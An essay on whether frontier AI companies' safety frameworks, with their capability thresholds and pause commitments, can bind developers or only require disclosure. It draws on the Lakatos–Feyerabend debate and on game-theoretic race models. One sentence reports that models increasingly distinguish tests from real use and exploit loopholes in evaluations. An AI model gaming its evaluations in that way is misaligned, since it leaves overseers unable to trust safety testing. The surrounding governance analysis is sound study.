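# Whether general safety principles can bind individual AI developers or only require disclosure

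## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence systems publish rules for deciding when a system is too dangerous to develop further or release. These rules are general in that a company writes them before it knows which model they will apply to or what its competitors will be doing. This raises an old philosophical question, whether a general rule of method can settle what one person should do next or can only require that person to work honestly and competently. It also raises a policy question, whether safety rules should be enforceable duties or advice that the law backs only by making companies disclose the risks they run.

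### The opening case

Suppose a company has just trained a new model. Its tests suggest, but don't prove, that the model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The company's published rules require strong protection against theft and misuse of any model with that ability, and its engineers need three more months to build that protection. A rival plans to release a similar model next month, and nobody outside the rival knows how well protected that model will be. The company can release its own model now, keep it for its own staff, or stop work on it until the protections are ready. What can a general safety principle require the company to do?

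In August 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattack in the company's own rules. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached that level and judged its own safeguards good enough for release, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters*.

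The pressure from the rival is realistic too. In WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waits three months could therefore lose its lead.

Keeping the model in-house does not easily solve the problem. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who described staff debates over whether to reserve the strongest models for internal use or stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

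### The basic terms

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. "Developer" here means the company unless the text specifies a person. A *safety framework* is the document in which such a company sets out how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its models. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Most of this risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second *International AI Safety Report*, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

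Most frameworks center on the *capability threshold*, a level of ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, for example, sets one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI uses two grades. A model is "High" if it significantly amplifies existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. The grade matters in the opening case because OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so a company with that rule could not comply merely by delaying release.

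A threshold concerns what a model can do, whether or not anyone has yet used it to cause harm. It is therefore hard to know when a model has crossed one, and unsettled test results like the one in the opening case are ordinary. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

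A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers the risk. Some safeguards aim to prevent misuse of the model, by blocking dangerous requests or watching accounts for signs of abuse. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because a thief who copies them has the model.

A *pause commitment* is a promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place. Microsoft, for example, promises to pause both development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. That count predates Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pause commitment. Some promises include an *escape clause*, which lets the company relax them, usually if a competitor has not made the same promise.

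### Four levels of demand

The table ranks by strength four demands that a safety principle can place on the developer in the opening case. A demand is stronger when it leaves less of the decision to the developer.

| Level | Demand | Who decides what is safe enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candour | Tell the truth about the risk | The developer, case by case |
| 2. Competence | Assess the risk properly | The developer, on evidence that meets a professional standard |
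| 3. Own rules | Keep the rules you published | The developer, in advance |
| 4. Outside standard | Meet a standard someone else set | A legislature, regulator or court |

A duty of candour would allow the company to release the model tomorrow if it published that its tests could not rule out the dangerous ability and that the protections are three months away. If it is going ahead because of the rival, it would have to say that too. Anthropic accepts a duty of this kind in its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its *marginal risk* is small, meaning the risk the developer adds to what other developers would create anyway. The company in the opening case could argue that its model adds little risk because the rival will soon release a similar one. A duty of candour allows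 that argument as long as the company does not use it to hide how large the total risk is.

Under candour alone, a company that never looked for a danger can truthfully report that it knows of none. Competence addresses this by requiring tests that draw out everything the model can do. METR found an intention to do this in seven of the twelve frameworks, and Anthropic promises significant effort in investigating the case for risk. But competence is limited by the science of testing, and Bengio and colleagues report that testing before release has become less reliable, because models more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In the opening case, competence might delay the release for some weeks while the company tried to resolve its doubtful result, but the company could still release the model once it had resolved the result or explained why it could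 not.

What the third level requires depends on the framework the company wrote. Under Microsoft's rule, the company would pause. Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, it would also have to hold the model back at first, but perhaps not for long. OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", which drew criticism at the time (Fortune, 2025). Before doing so, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and satisfy itself that the overall risk of severe harm did not meaningfully rise. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The rival in the opening case has not released anything yet, so the company could not use the clause today, though it might be able to next month. The wording may also change,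 since OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic's rules would probably not require a pause. Anthropic promises to delay models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Even if the model in the opening case were that powerful, neither promise would apply, because the rival is close behind and its safeguards are unknown. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and it requires approval from its board and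 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, when a decision to go ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

Relying on companies to keep their own rules has two further weaknesses. First, the company that wrote the rules usually interprets them. At OpenAI, the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, including whether to accept leftover risk. With Astra, OpenAI set the threshold and then judged for itself that the safeguards were enough. Second, if crossing a threshold sets off expensive safeguards or a pause, a company has a reason not to announce that a model has crossed it, so a strict promise at level 3 can undermine the honest assessment it depends on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that this incentive was part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its framework.

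Under an outside standard, the company no longer decides which protections are enough. If the standard requires protections that the company has not finished, the company must delay its model. If its rival is held to the same standard and must also wait, the company loses much of its reason to hurry. No lower level can do this, because each addresses one developer's conduct without constraining its competitors. Anthropic itself writes that its industry recommendations would probably work best if third parties governed all the relevant frontier developers and judged their safety arguments.

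The levels are not necessarily in order of safety, since a legislature could set a standard weaker than a good company's own framework. Some cases are mixed. For example, signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, but they define the tiers of risk themselves.

### Three senses of "binding"

People who disagree over whether a safety commitment "binds" a developer often mean different things by the word. A principle may bind by giving the developer a reason to act that would hold even if nobody were watching. It may bind because a developer that breaks it can lose customers or staff, or attract regulators' attention. Or it may bind because a court or regulator can enforce it.

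In September 2026 six technology executives, including Amodei and the heads of Google and Meta, signed a White House accord on controls and audits for frontier models. President Trump called it morally binding. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Both descriptions can be true, because signing gives the signatory a reason to keep the promise, and may make breaking it embarrassing, without giving anyone a right to sue.

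There are other ways a rule can be binding in one sense but not another. Williams and Freund write that Anthropic's old pause commitment "raised the reputational stakes" of releasing a model without adequate safeguards. That is binding as cost, and it would hold even if Anthropic were right that pausing alone could make the world less safe, and so had a strong reason to break its word. A rule with legal force may also impose little cost. An enforceable fine may change nothing if it is small compared with the revenue from a release.

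Companies separate the legal sense from the others in their own documents. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* but continues to use its voluntary Preparedness Framework, which contains the High and Critical thresholds, where its practices go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents to address legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

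Any of the four levels can bind in any of the three senses. A developer can be bound to candour by conscience, reputation or statute. The same is true of keeping its own rules, which California's law makes a legal duty. Readers therefore learn little from the label "non-binding" unless they know which level and which sense it refers to.

### Why the two questions belong together

The philosophical and political questions are both about whether publicly judging conduct can substitute for directing it. Imre Lakatos, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, distinguished *appraisal*, a judgement of how well a project is doing by a stated standard, from *advice* about what someone should do next. In the opening case, everyone might agree with the appraisal that the model is dangerous and the protections are not ready. The company could accept that appraisal and still reject advice to hold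 the model back. The main argument for rejecting such advice comes from Anthropic, which says that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. Whether the argument is sound in a given month depends on what the rival will do, which a rule written years earlier cannot specify.

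The same step remains under a disclosure law. The law requires the company to publish its appraisal and relies on customers, employees, investors or voters who read it to apply pressure. Williams and Freund expect a company to face less pressure if it reports that the risk is unacceptably high and justifies release anyway than if it breaks a promise to pause.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more hopeful about public example. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies then became much more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party and gives no figures, and a hiring advantage is small compared with a lead of several months. He does not rest his case on it either, since he writes in the same essay that the risk depends on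 whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back, and he proposes legislation.

Anthropic has shown that a developer can slow down without a law requiring it to. In November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the first stage of training its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will decide in January whether to extend it, based on its own assessment of its safety progress.

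## Can a general method tell an individual what to do? Lakatos, Feyerabend and Musgrave

In the late 1960s and the 1970s, philosophers of science argued over whether a poor appraisal of a line of research implies any advice for the scientist pursuing it. Lakatos had proposed general standards for judging such research. Feyerabend objected that the standards would either require scientists to do harmful things or require nothing of them. Lakatos answered that a person may continue a risky project if he is honest about how it is going.

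### Progressive and degenerating research programmes

Scientists rarely abandon a theory because one prediction fails. Lakatos (1978), in *The methodology of scientific research programmes*, therefore judged whole research programmes rather than single theories. Scientists in a programme share a "hard core" of assumptions that they refuse to give up, and a "protective belt" of secondary assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. In Newton's programme, the core was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. When a planet strayed from its predicted path, Newtonians kept the laws and rechecked their assumptions about how the atmosphere bends light, or proposed an unseen planet whose pull would explain the deviation.

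Since scientists can protect almost any core in this way, Lakatos needed a test to separate good programmes from bad ones, and he chose the prediction of new facts. A programme is *progressive* while its theory keeps predicting things nobody expected and some of the predictions come true. It is *degenerating* when its members only explain facts after chance or a rival programme has brought them to light. The followers of Descartes, for example, explained everything that the Newtonians had predicted, but only afterwards. Scientists can shelve a programme when a rival keeps explaining more.

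Such a verdict can take a long time. A programme that is far behind may recover, and Lakatos did not demand progress at every step. He thought people can be wise only after the event and that neither side should treat a lead as final. But he did insist that someone record the score and display it publicly "at all times", so that a scientist who backs the losing side does so openly.

### Feyerabend's dilemma

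If a losing programme may recover, when should a scientist leave it? Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, complained that Lakatos had told his readers nothing unless he gave them criteria they could use at the time. Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), made a similar complaint into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Lakatos rejects the rule that scientists should drop a theory as soon as evidence contradicts it, because promising theories need time to develop.
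2. A standard that allows time can guide a decision only if it includes a time limit. Without a limit, a scientist can always answer that the bad stretch may be the beginning of a much longer advance.
3. Any time limit brings back the original problem. The programme might recover a year after the limit expires, and if it was reasonable to wait until then, it is hard to say why it isn't reasonable to wait a little longer.
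4. So the standard either ends some programmes that would have recovered or never requires anyone to stop.

Feyerabend thought it was worth being patient with a theory that seems refuted, because scientists can improve it until it copes with the difficulties, and because contrary experiments are sometimes wrong. He noted that scientists took about 25 years to account satisfactorily for the disturbances in D. C. Miller's repetition of the Michelson–Morley experiment, a famous attempt to detect the Earth's motion through space. He called a standard without a time limit a "verbal ornament".

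Feyerabend pressed the point further in his book *Against Method* (1975), which he dedicated to Lakatos as a "fellow-anarchist". He argued that a standard that lets people do whatever they like hardly differs from the principle "anything goes". He meant that slogan partly as a challenge. He thought any stricter rule would condemn some work that his readers considered great science, such as Galileo's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains the charge against Lakatos by comparing Lakatos's standards to a police force that can call people criminals but never arrest them.

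Feyerabend shows that any time limit will sometimes end a good programme. This is a strong argument against anyone who claims to have a rule that never does so, but a weaker one against a rule meant only to do well on average. A funder who stops paying after ten years without results will sometimes lose a discovery, but the money may produce more discoveries elsewhere. To show that no limit is worth having, Feyerabend would also need to compare what is lost by stopping too early with what is lost by never stopping.

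### Lakatos's reply

Lakatos answered in a note to his essay "History of science and its rational reconstructions", first published in 1971. He wrote, without setting a time limit, that one may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even after that, but must not "deny its poor public record". He thought Feyerabend and Kuhn had confused appraising a programme with giving firm advice about what to do. In his view, it is perfectly rational to play a risky game as long as one doesn't deceive oneself about the risk.

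Lakatos's standard is more than "anything goes". If two scientists work on the same failing programme, one might publish a list of its failed predictions and explain why she still has hope, while the other redescribes each failure as a success. They do the same research, but Lakatos's standard condemns only the second scientist. He used this distinction to answer his former student Alan Musgrave, who had asked when loyalty to a programme stops being rational and needs another explanation, such as a psychological one. Lakatos thought that depended on whether the scientist was honest, so he didn't need to specify a time.

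However, Feyerabend still gets much of what he wanted under this reply. Lakatos's standard governs what scientists may claim about their research and leaves them free to choose what to study. On the scale of four demands, it requires candour and enough competence to record successes and failures accurately, but it never requires anyone to stop a line of research.

It is also hard to reconcile with how Lakatos presented his method. He promised rules for the "elimination" of whole research programmes, and said that his approach had "more teeth" than an older one that left such decisions to common sense. Feyerabend had accused Kuhn of encouraging readers to treat his account of science as a recipe while leaving himself free to say that he was only describing science. Lakatos is open to a similar complaint, because his rules sound like instructions but do not clearly bind anyone.

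### Advice to editors and funders

Lakatos did want someone to act on his appraisals. Immediately after defending the risky game, he added that people who stick to a degenerating programme can mostly do so only in private. He thought journal editors should refuse their papers, which he expected to contain either solemn restatements of their position or verbal adjustments that explain away contrary evidence. He also thought research foundations should refuse them money.

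This is plainly advice, and Lakatos bases it on the appraisal, but he addresses it to the people whose help the researcher needs rather than to the researcher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry presents him as declining to advise either scientists or the agencies that fund them, but his note contradicts the part about funders. The entry compares his methodology to a police force that cannot make arrests, yet it would have some power of enforcement if editors and foundations did as he asked.

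A researcher who loses access to journals and money may have to stop. A theorist with a secure salary can carry on alone, but an experimenter who needs a laboratory usually can't. Funders who follow Lakatos's advice will therefore sometimes end programmes that would have recovered, so he faces Feyerabend's objection again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example that is embarrassing for Lakatos. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement and active help, published an appraisal of research on why groups differ in their average scores on intelligence tests. He judged that the programme explaining the differences by environment was degenerating compared with the one explaining them by heredity. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that people were scoring far higher than their parents' or grandparents' generation had. Heredity could not explain those gains, and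 the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that had acted on the 1974 appraisal would have refused money to the programme that later proved stronger. The episode shows how quickly an appraisal can go out of date, even one that Lakatos helped to make. It doesn't prove that refusing the money would have done lasting damage, because Flynn might have made his discovery anyway.

Lakatos anticipated some of this trouble. He admitted in a footnote that decisions to reject papers and refuse funding would be controversial and require common sense. He compared his method to a judge who directs a jury on what to look for, and he wanted those who lost to be able to appeal.

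One can also consistently allow a scientist to continue while telling a foundation not to fund her. The scientist is mainly risking her own time, whereas the foundation is spending money that other applicants could use. But if that is the reason for treating them differently, then what a person may do after a bad appraisal depends partly on whose resources are at stake, which the standards for good and bad research do not cover.

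### Musgrave's attempt to derive advice

Lakatos died in 1974, before he could publish an answer to *Against Method*. Feyerabend, among others, suggested that Lakatos had an answer, or would have had one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is sceptical, because Feyerabend had been sending Lakatos drafts of the argument for six years, and in the surviving letters Lakatos cheerfully threatens to demolish Feyerabend but develops no counterargument.

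In *Method or Madness?* (1976), Musgrave asked whether anyone could rescue Lakatos's method from "epistemological anarchism", Feyerabend's name for his own position. In a section called "Appraisals and Advice", he argued deductively that a methodology should offer advice to working scientists as well as a means of appraisal. He thus gave up the defence that Lakatos had chosen. The issue was already familiar, and Musgrave cites P. Quinn's 1972 article on problems in Lakatos's method, *Methodological Appraisal and Heuristic Advice*.

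It is easier to see why such an argument is difficult with a simple example in view. This one isn't Musgrave's own, but it shows what a derivation of advice has to accomplish:

1. Programme A has made more progress than programme B.
2. A programme that has made more progress so far will probably make more progress in future.
3. A scientist should work on whichever programme will probably make more progress.
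4. Therefore a scientist should work on programme A.

Only the first line is an appraisal. The second is a principle of induction, because it treats past success as a sign of future success, and Lakatos's attitude to induction was mixed. He had learned from Karl Popper, who taught that evidence can refute theories but never support them. Yet Lakatos conceded that without some inductive principle, science would be a mere game, with nothing to connect its rules to the discovery of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he urged Popper to accept a "whiff" of induction after scorning inductivism elsewhere. Without some such principle, a programme's past success gives no reason to expect that it will succeed in future.

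The third line is doubtful even for people who accept induction. A scientist may do more good by working on a long shot that few others are pursuing. She may also have a reason to work on a theory she believes is wrong. According to Lakatos, Newton developed Descartes's theory, in which whirling fluid carries the planets around the sun, to show that it conflicted with the known laws of planetary motion. Advice for a whole field might also differ from advice for each of its members. *The Independence Thesis* (Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks, 2011) offers a formal proof that this is possible.

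*Musgrave's “Appraisals and Advice”* (1978), a discussion piece in the journal *Philosophy of Science*, examines Musgrave's premises one by one and argues that they raise questions he would have to answer for his attempt to succeed. The paper calls the victory "Pyrrhic" if its objections work, because it also rejects the view that methodologies give no advice. The dispute was therefore about how Musgrave reached his conclusion, and weaknesses in his premises do not vindicate Lakatos.

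Musgrave later co-wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on Lakatos. It mentions his 1976 attempt and says that Feyerabend's dilemma is still "very much, an open problem" for Lakatos's method. The entry still says this after a substantial revision in June 2026.

Despite this difficulty, appraisal can still help someone who has to decide. A scientist who learns that her programme has failed ten times in a row has a new reason to leave it. But she has to weigh that reason against others, including what she expects to happen next, what she could do instead and how large a loss she could bear. Whoever writes a general standard in advance can't know these things about her.

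### Applying the argument to AI developers

Feyerabend's dilemma applies quite well to frontier AI developers, though only by analogy, since none of these philosophers was discussing AI companies. If a safety framework requires the company in the opening case to hold its model back until the protections are ready, it will sometimes delay a model that would have done no harm. If the framework only requires an honest assessment, the company can report that the model is dangerous and release it the same day. Anthropic regularly publishes Risk Reports that give its assessment of the risk and its reasons for proceeding. These are the kind of public record that Lakatos wanted, but they are open to the same complaint, that a company can disclose a danger and proceed anyway.

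Capability thresholds are closer to Popper's approach than to Lakatos's. A developer with a threshold specifies in advance what result would make it strengthen its safeguards or stop, much as Popper wanted scientists to specify in advance what result would make them give up a theory. Lakatos objected that a sufficiently resourceful scientist can defend any theory against any result. Similarly, a developer that gets an alarming test result can question the test, reinterpret the threshold or decide that its existing safeguards are enough.

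Any of these responses might be correct, and Lakatos's distinction suggests a way to tell. He asked whether scientists who adjusted a theory went on to predict something new or merely explained the failure away. A developer that blames a worrying result on a flawed test could predict what a better test will show, run that test and publish the outcome. If it never risks such a prediction and always finds a reason why its latest model falls just short of the threshold, its assurances are degenerating in much the same sense as a failing research programme.

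The analogy is weaker in several other ways. One is that Lakatos and Feyerabend worried about rules that would end a research programme, whereas a mistaken three-month pause only delays a model. Feyerabend's objection to strict standards therefore has less force against a commitment to pause than against a foundation's refusal to fund research. The objection regains some force if the delay lets a careless rival take the lead, as Anthropic fears.

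Lakatos could tell Kuhn that verdicts on physics must wait for hindsight, because a long wait does physics little harm. But an AI developer that waits for hindsight about a catastrophic risk may learn the answer only when the catastrophe happens. It needs criteria that it can apply before release, even if they are somewhat arbitrary and will sometimes be wrong. Feyerabend's point that any limit is open to challenge applies here too, but it is a poor reason to have no limit when the harm from having none could be irreversible.

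Keeping score is also harder with AI models than with scientific theories. Astronomers anywhere could look for a comet that a Newtonian had predicted, but outsiders usually can't examine an unreleased model. They depend on the developer to run the tests and report the results, which makes a duty to display the score less valuable.

Finally, AI companies have no close equivalent of Lakatos's editors and foundations. Investors and large customers could withhold money from a developer that reports unacceptable risks, but they may profit if the developer goes ahead. A company with enough revenue of its own may not need their permission. Lakatos could let individuals gamble because he expected other people to limit how far the gamble went. If nobody can do that, his tolerance for honest risk-takers allows much more than he intended.

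### Who bears the loss

The main limit of the comparison is that Lakatos's risky game mostly endangers the player. A scientist who spends ten years on a failing programme loses ten years of work and perhaps her reputation. Other people may lose some research money and journal space, which are the losses Lakatos asked foundations and editors to prevent. A dangerous AI model can do most of its harm to people outside the company. If criminals used the model in the opening case to shut down a hospital's computers, patients who had no part in the decision to release it would suffer, and an honest report would not make their injuries less serious.

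Lakatos was defending the rationality of taking a risk, but a rational risk can still be wrong to take. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend may know the exact odds of a collision, be honest with himself about them, and have an excellent reason to hurry, but he has no right to gamble with the lives of the people coming the other way. The company in the opening case could similarly meet Lakatos's standard fully and still owe the public more than honesty.

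Lakatos's own position contains a hint of this. He let people pursue a failing programme in private, but he also let journals refuse to publish it and funders refuse to support it. By extension, a developer could take whatever risks stayed within the company, while outsiders would have a say over risks that reached them. Lakatos never made that argument, and it is difficult to apply to AI because even a model used only by a company's own staff can endanger outsiders if someone steals it.

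A developer might reply that holding back can also endanger the public. If a careless rival would otherwise take the lead, people outside the company are at risk whatever it does, so the fact that they bear the loss doesn't settle whether it should wait. This is a serious reply, but it means the developer can no longer defend the release as a gamble it knowingly chose. The developer has to show that other people will be safer if it goes ahead, and those people have good reason to want someone other than the developer to judge whether that is true.

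## Why a rule for the whole field may not settle one developer's choice

A rule can be right for a field and still leave each member unsure what to do. AI developers face this problem in two forms. Sometimes the field needs its members to do different things, and the rule doesn't specify who does which. Sometimes everyone would be better off if all of them followed the rule, but each would gain by breaking it.

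### Dividing the work among scientists

Suppose two scientists want to solve the same problem. Method A has a 50% chance of solving it and method B has a 30% chance, and a second person working on either method adds nothing. If both scientists choose A, they succeed half the time. If they split up, and the methods succeed or fail independently, both methods fail with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so the pair succeeds 65% of the time. They should therefore split up, but this gives neither of them a reason to be the one who takes B.

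Kitcher's *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) builds a theory on cases like this. It compares how an imagined philosopher-monarch would assign scientists to methods with what happens when every scientist picks the most promising method. In Kitcher's fable, all the chemists in a community choose the more promising of two methods for finding a molecule's structure. They never find it, because only the other method would have worked.

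Kitcher let a method's chance of success rise with the number of people using it, quickly at first and then more slowly. In one version the chance is p(1 − e^(−kn)), where n is the number of workers, p is the chance with unlimited workers, and k measures how much each extra worker helps. With N scientists in all, the best number to put on the better method is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/2k. For 20 scientists, the two methods above and k = 0.1, this puts about 13 people on A and 7 on B. The community then succeeds about 51% of the time, compared with 43% if everyone uses A. (Kitcher assumed, to keep the algebra simple, that the two methods can't both succeed.)

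The formula gives the number seven but doesn't identify the seven people. Kitcher wrote that scientists should agree in advance that someone may have to pursue an inferior theory, and that the job "may fall to X". Musgrave thought a methodology should advise working scientists, so he would have needed some way to tell X that the job was hers.

Kitcher's own solution relied on ambition. If whoever solves the problem wins a prize, a scientist may prefer a less promising method that fewer competitors are pursuing. Michael Strevens later used a similar argument to defend the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that the rule also discourages scientists from repeating each other's experiments, so its benefits depend on first results being reliable.

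The argument from ambition can fail even in the two-person example. If two scientists both work on method A, each has a 25% chance of the prize. If the methods can't both succeed, moving to B raises the mover's chance to 30%, so one of them will move. But if the methods are independent and a coin toss settles a tie, moving lowers that chance to 22.5%. Both then stay on A, although the pair would still have a better chance of success if they split up. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg have criticized both Kitcher's and Strevens's models, as the project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* records. They argue that small changes in the assumptions undo the results.

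AI companies sometimes make this kind of argument. Part of Anthropic's case against pausing unilaterally is that a careful developer needs to stay near the frontier to do safety research. Even if the field does need one careful developer there, it doesn't follow that any particular company should be the one, and every company can claim the role. Nor will companies' own ambitions lead some to the frontier and others to hold back, because the money is at the frontier and holding back brings no comparable reward.

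### Two developers and a shared risk

The scientists needed to do different things, whereas developers with dangerous models may all need to wait. The difficulty then is that a developer doesn't benefit from waiting.

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to proceed with a dangerous model or hold it back. Each would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and each one that proceeds raises the chance of a catastrophe by 5 percentage points. If only one proceeds, it gains 10 from its lead and the other loses 8. If both proceed, neither gets a lead. The table gives the first developer's expected payoff, then the second's.

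| | Second holds | Second proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| First holds | 0, 0 | −13, 5 |
| First proceeds | 5, −13 | −10, −10 |

Each developer does better by proceeding, whatever the other does. Proceeding gets it 5 instead of 0 if its rival holds, and −10 instead of −13 if its rival proceeds. So both proceed and get −10 each, when they could have had 0 by both holding. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which "everyone should hold" is good advice for the pair, but neither developer has a selfish reason to follow it.

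An added cost of more than 5 for proceeding reverses this. The cost could be a fine or the loss of customers and staff, but the company must bear it when it proceeds. If the company pays only when its own model causes a catastrophe, which happens one time in twenty, the penalty must exceed 100 to have the same effect, and a company that has just lost 100 may be unable to pay it.

A weak penalty, between 3 and 5, can turn the dilemma into another version of the scientists' problem. If the penalty is 4, a developer gains 1 by proceeding when its rival holds but loses 1 by proceeding when its rival also proceeds. Each developer wants to do the opposite of the other, so one will probably proceed and the other will hold, but the penalty doesn't determine which.

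Disclosure doesn't change the payoffs if nobody reacts to it, even if both developers publish that they are adding 5 points of risk. The table also leaves out the public's losses, so a catastrophe that also ruined a million other people would not change either company's incentives.

But the result depends on the numbers. If a lead were worth 4 instead of 10, a developer that proceeded alone would get −1, so it would hold if its rival held and proceed if its rival proceeded. This is a coordination problem, and honest disclosure could be enough to solve it, without any fine, by making each developer confident that the other will hold.

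Some executives describe their situation in roughly these terms. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has denied that developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If he is right, disclosure can do more than it does in the table. But Amodei's worry about enforcement suggests he expects someone to gain by cheating.

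Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, works out a larger version with three companies that choose how much of their computing power to spend on making models more capable. A company will accept one more month of delay only if it reduces the accumulated danger by at least Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With Gan's numbers, this threshold is 8.3% a month. Under a rule that set one pace for all three in the companies' own joint interest, the delay would be worthwhile at 0.25%. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the market, and the rest from each company counting only a third of the danger it creates.

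In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 75% when companies race and 6% under a common rule. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the figures as an illustration. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule still helps, but by less, reducing the risk to about 4%.

Gan also applies the model to the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed. If the accord's audits led every company to raise its safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power, risk in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. It would fall further if the companies did not respond by racing harder. A rule about safety work therefore loses some of its benefit if each company can still set its own pace.

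### Telling rivals about capabilities or safeguards

Disclosure informs competitors as well as the public, which may be dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures the enmity between teams.

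When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, a team that slightly cuts its safety raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. It also adds risk in the 1 in n cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. These effects balance at a safety level of s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, both choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero. The formulas give a risk of 33% if each team learns only its own capability, and 42% if everyone's capability is public.

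This is because, when information is public, the leader can see how close its rival is. It takes only as much care as its lead allows, so a narrow lead means weak precautions. Having no information is always safest in this model, but public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and capability matters little. With enmity (e) and the importance of capability (µ) both at 0.5, the risk is 50% with no information, 78% with private information and 67% with public information.

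This is a real objection to making companies publish how capable their unreleased models are. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so none can respond to what another does. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms adjust their speed continuously and reach a different conclusion. The firms risk disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily as safety research improves. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and they can keep pace with the threshold. In between, either outcome is possible, and one way to sustain restraint is for each firm to threaten to race forever if the other moves ahead of the threshold.

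That threat works only if the firms can detect a breakaway in time. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed and a firm can hide its new models for six months, that firm can gain the equivalent of three months' full-speed progress before its rival finds out. For some intermediate levels of danger, the firms can sustain restraint only if they can detect a breakaway quickly enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

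The two models reach different results because companies can use the information differently in each. A company that can only choose how much care to take may learn that it needs to hurry, while one that can match its rival's restraint or punish a breach may learn that it can wait. A capability disclosure law is thus more likely to help if companies already have some way to slow down together. Even then, more transparency isn't always better. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a decision to stop is permanent, Fudenberg and Koh find that faster detection can lead each firm to wait until it has seen the other stop. When the firms only partly trust each other, some extra transparency can destroy an agreement to stop early, and a further increase can restore it.

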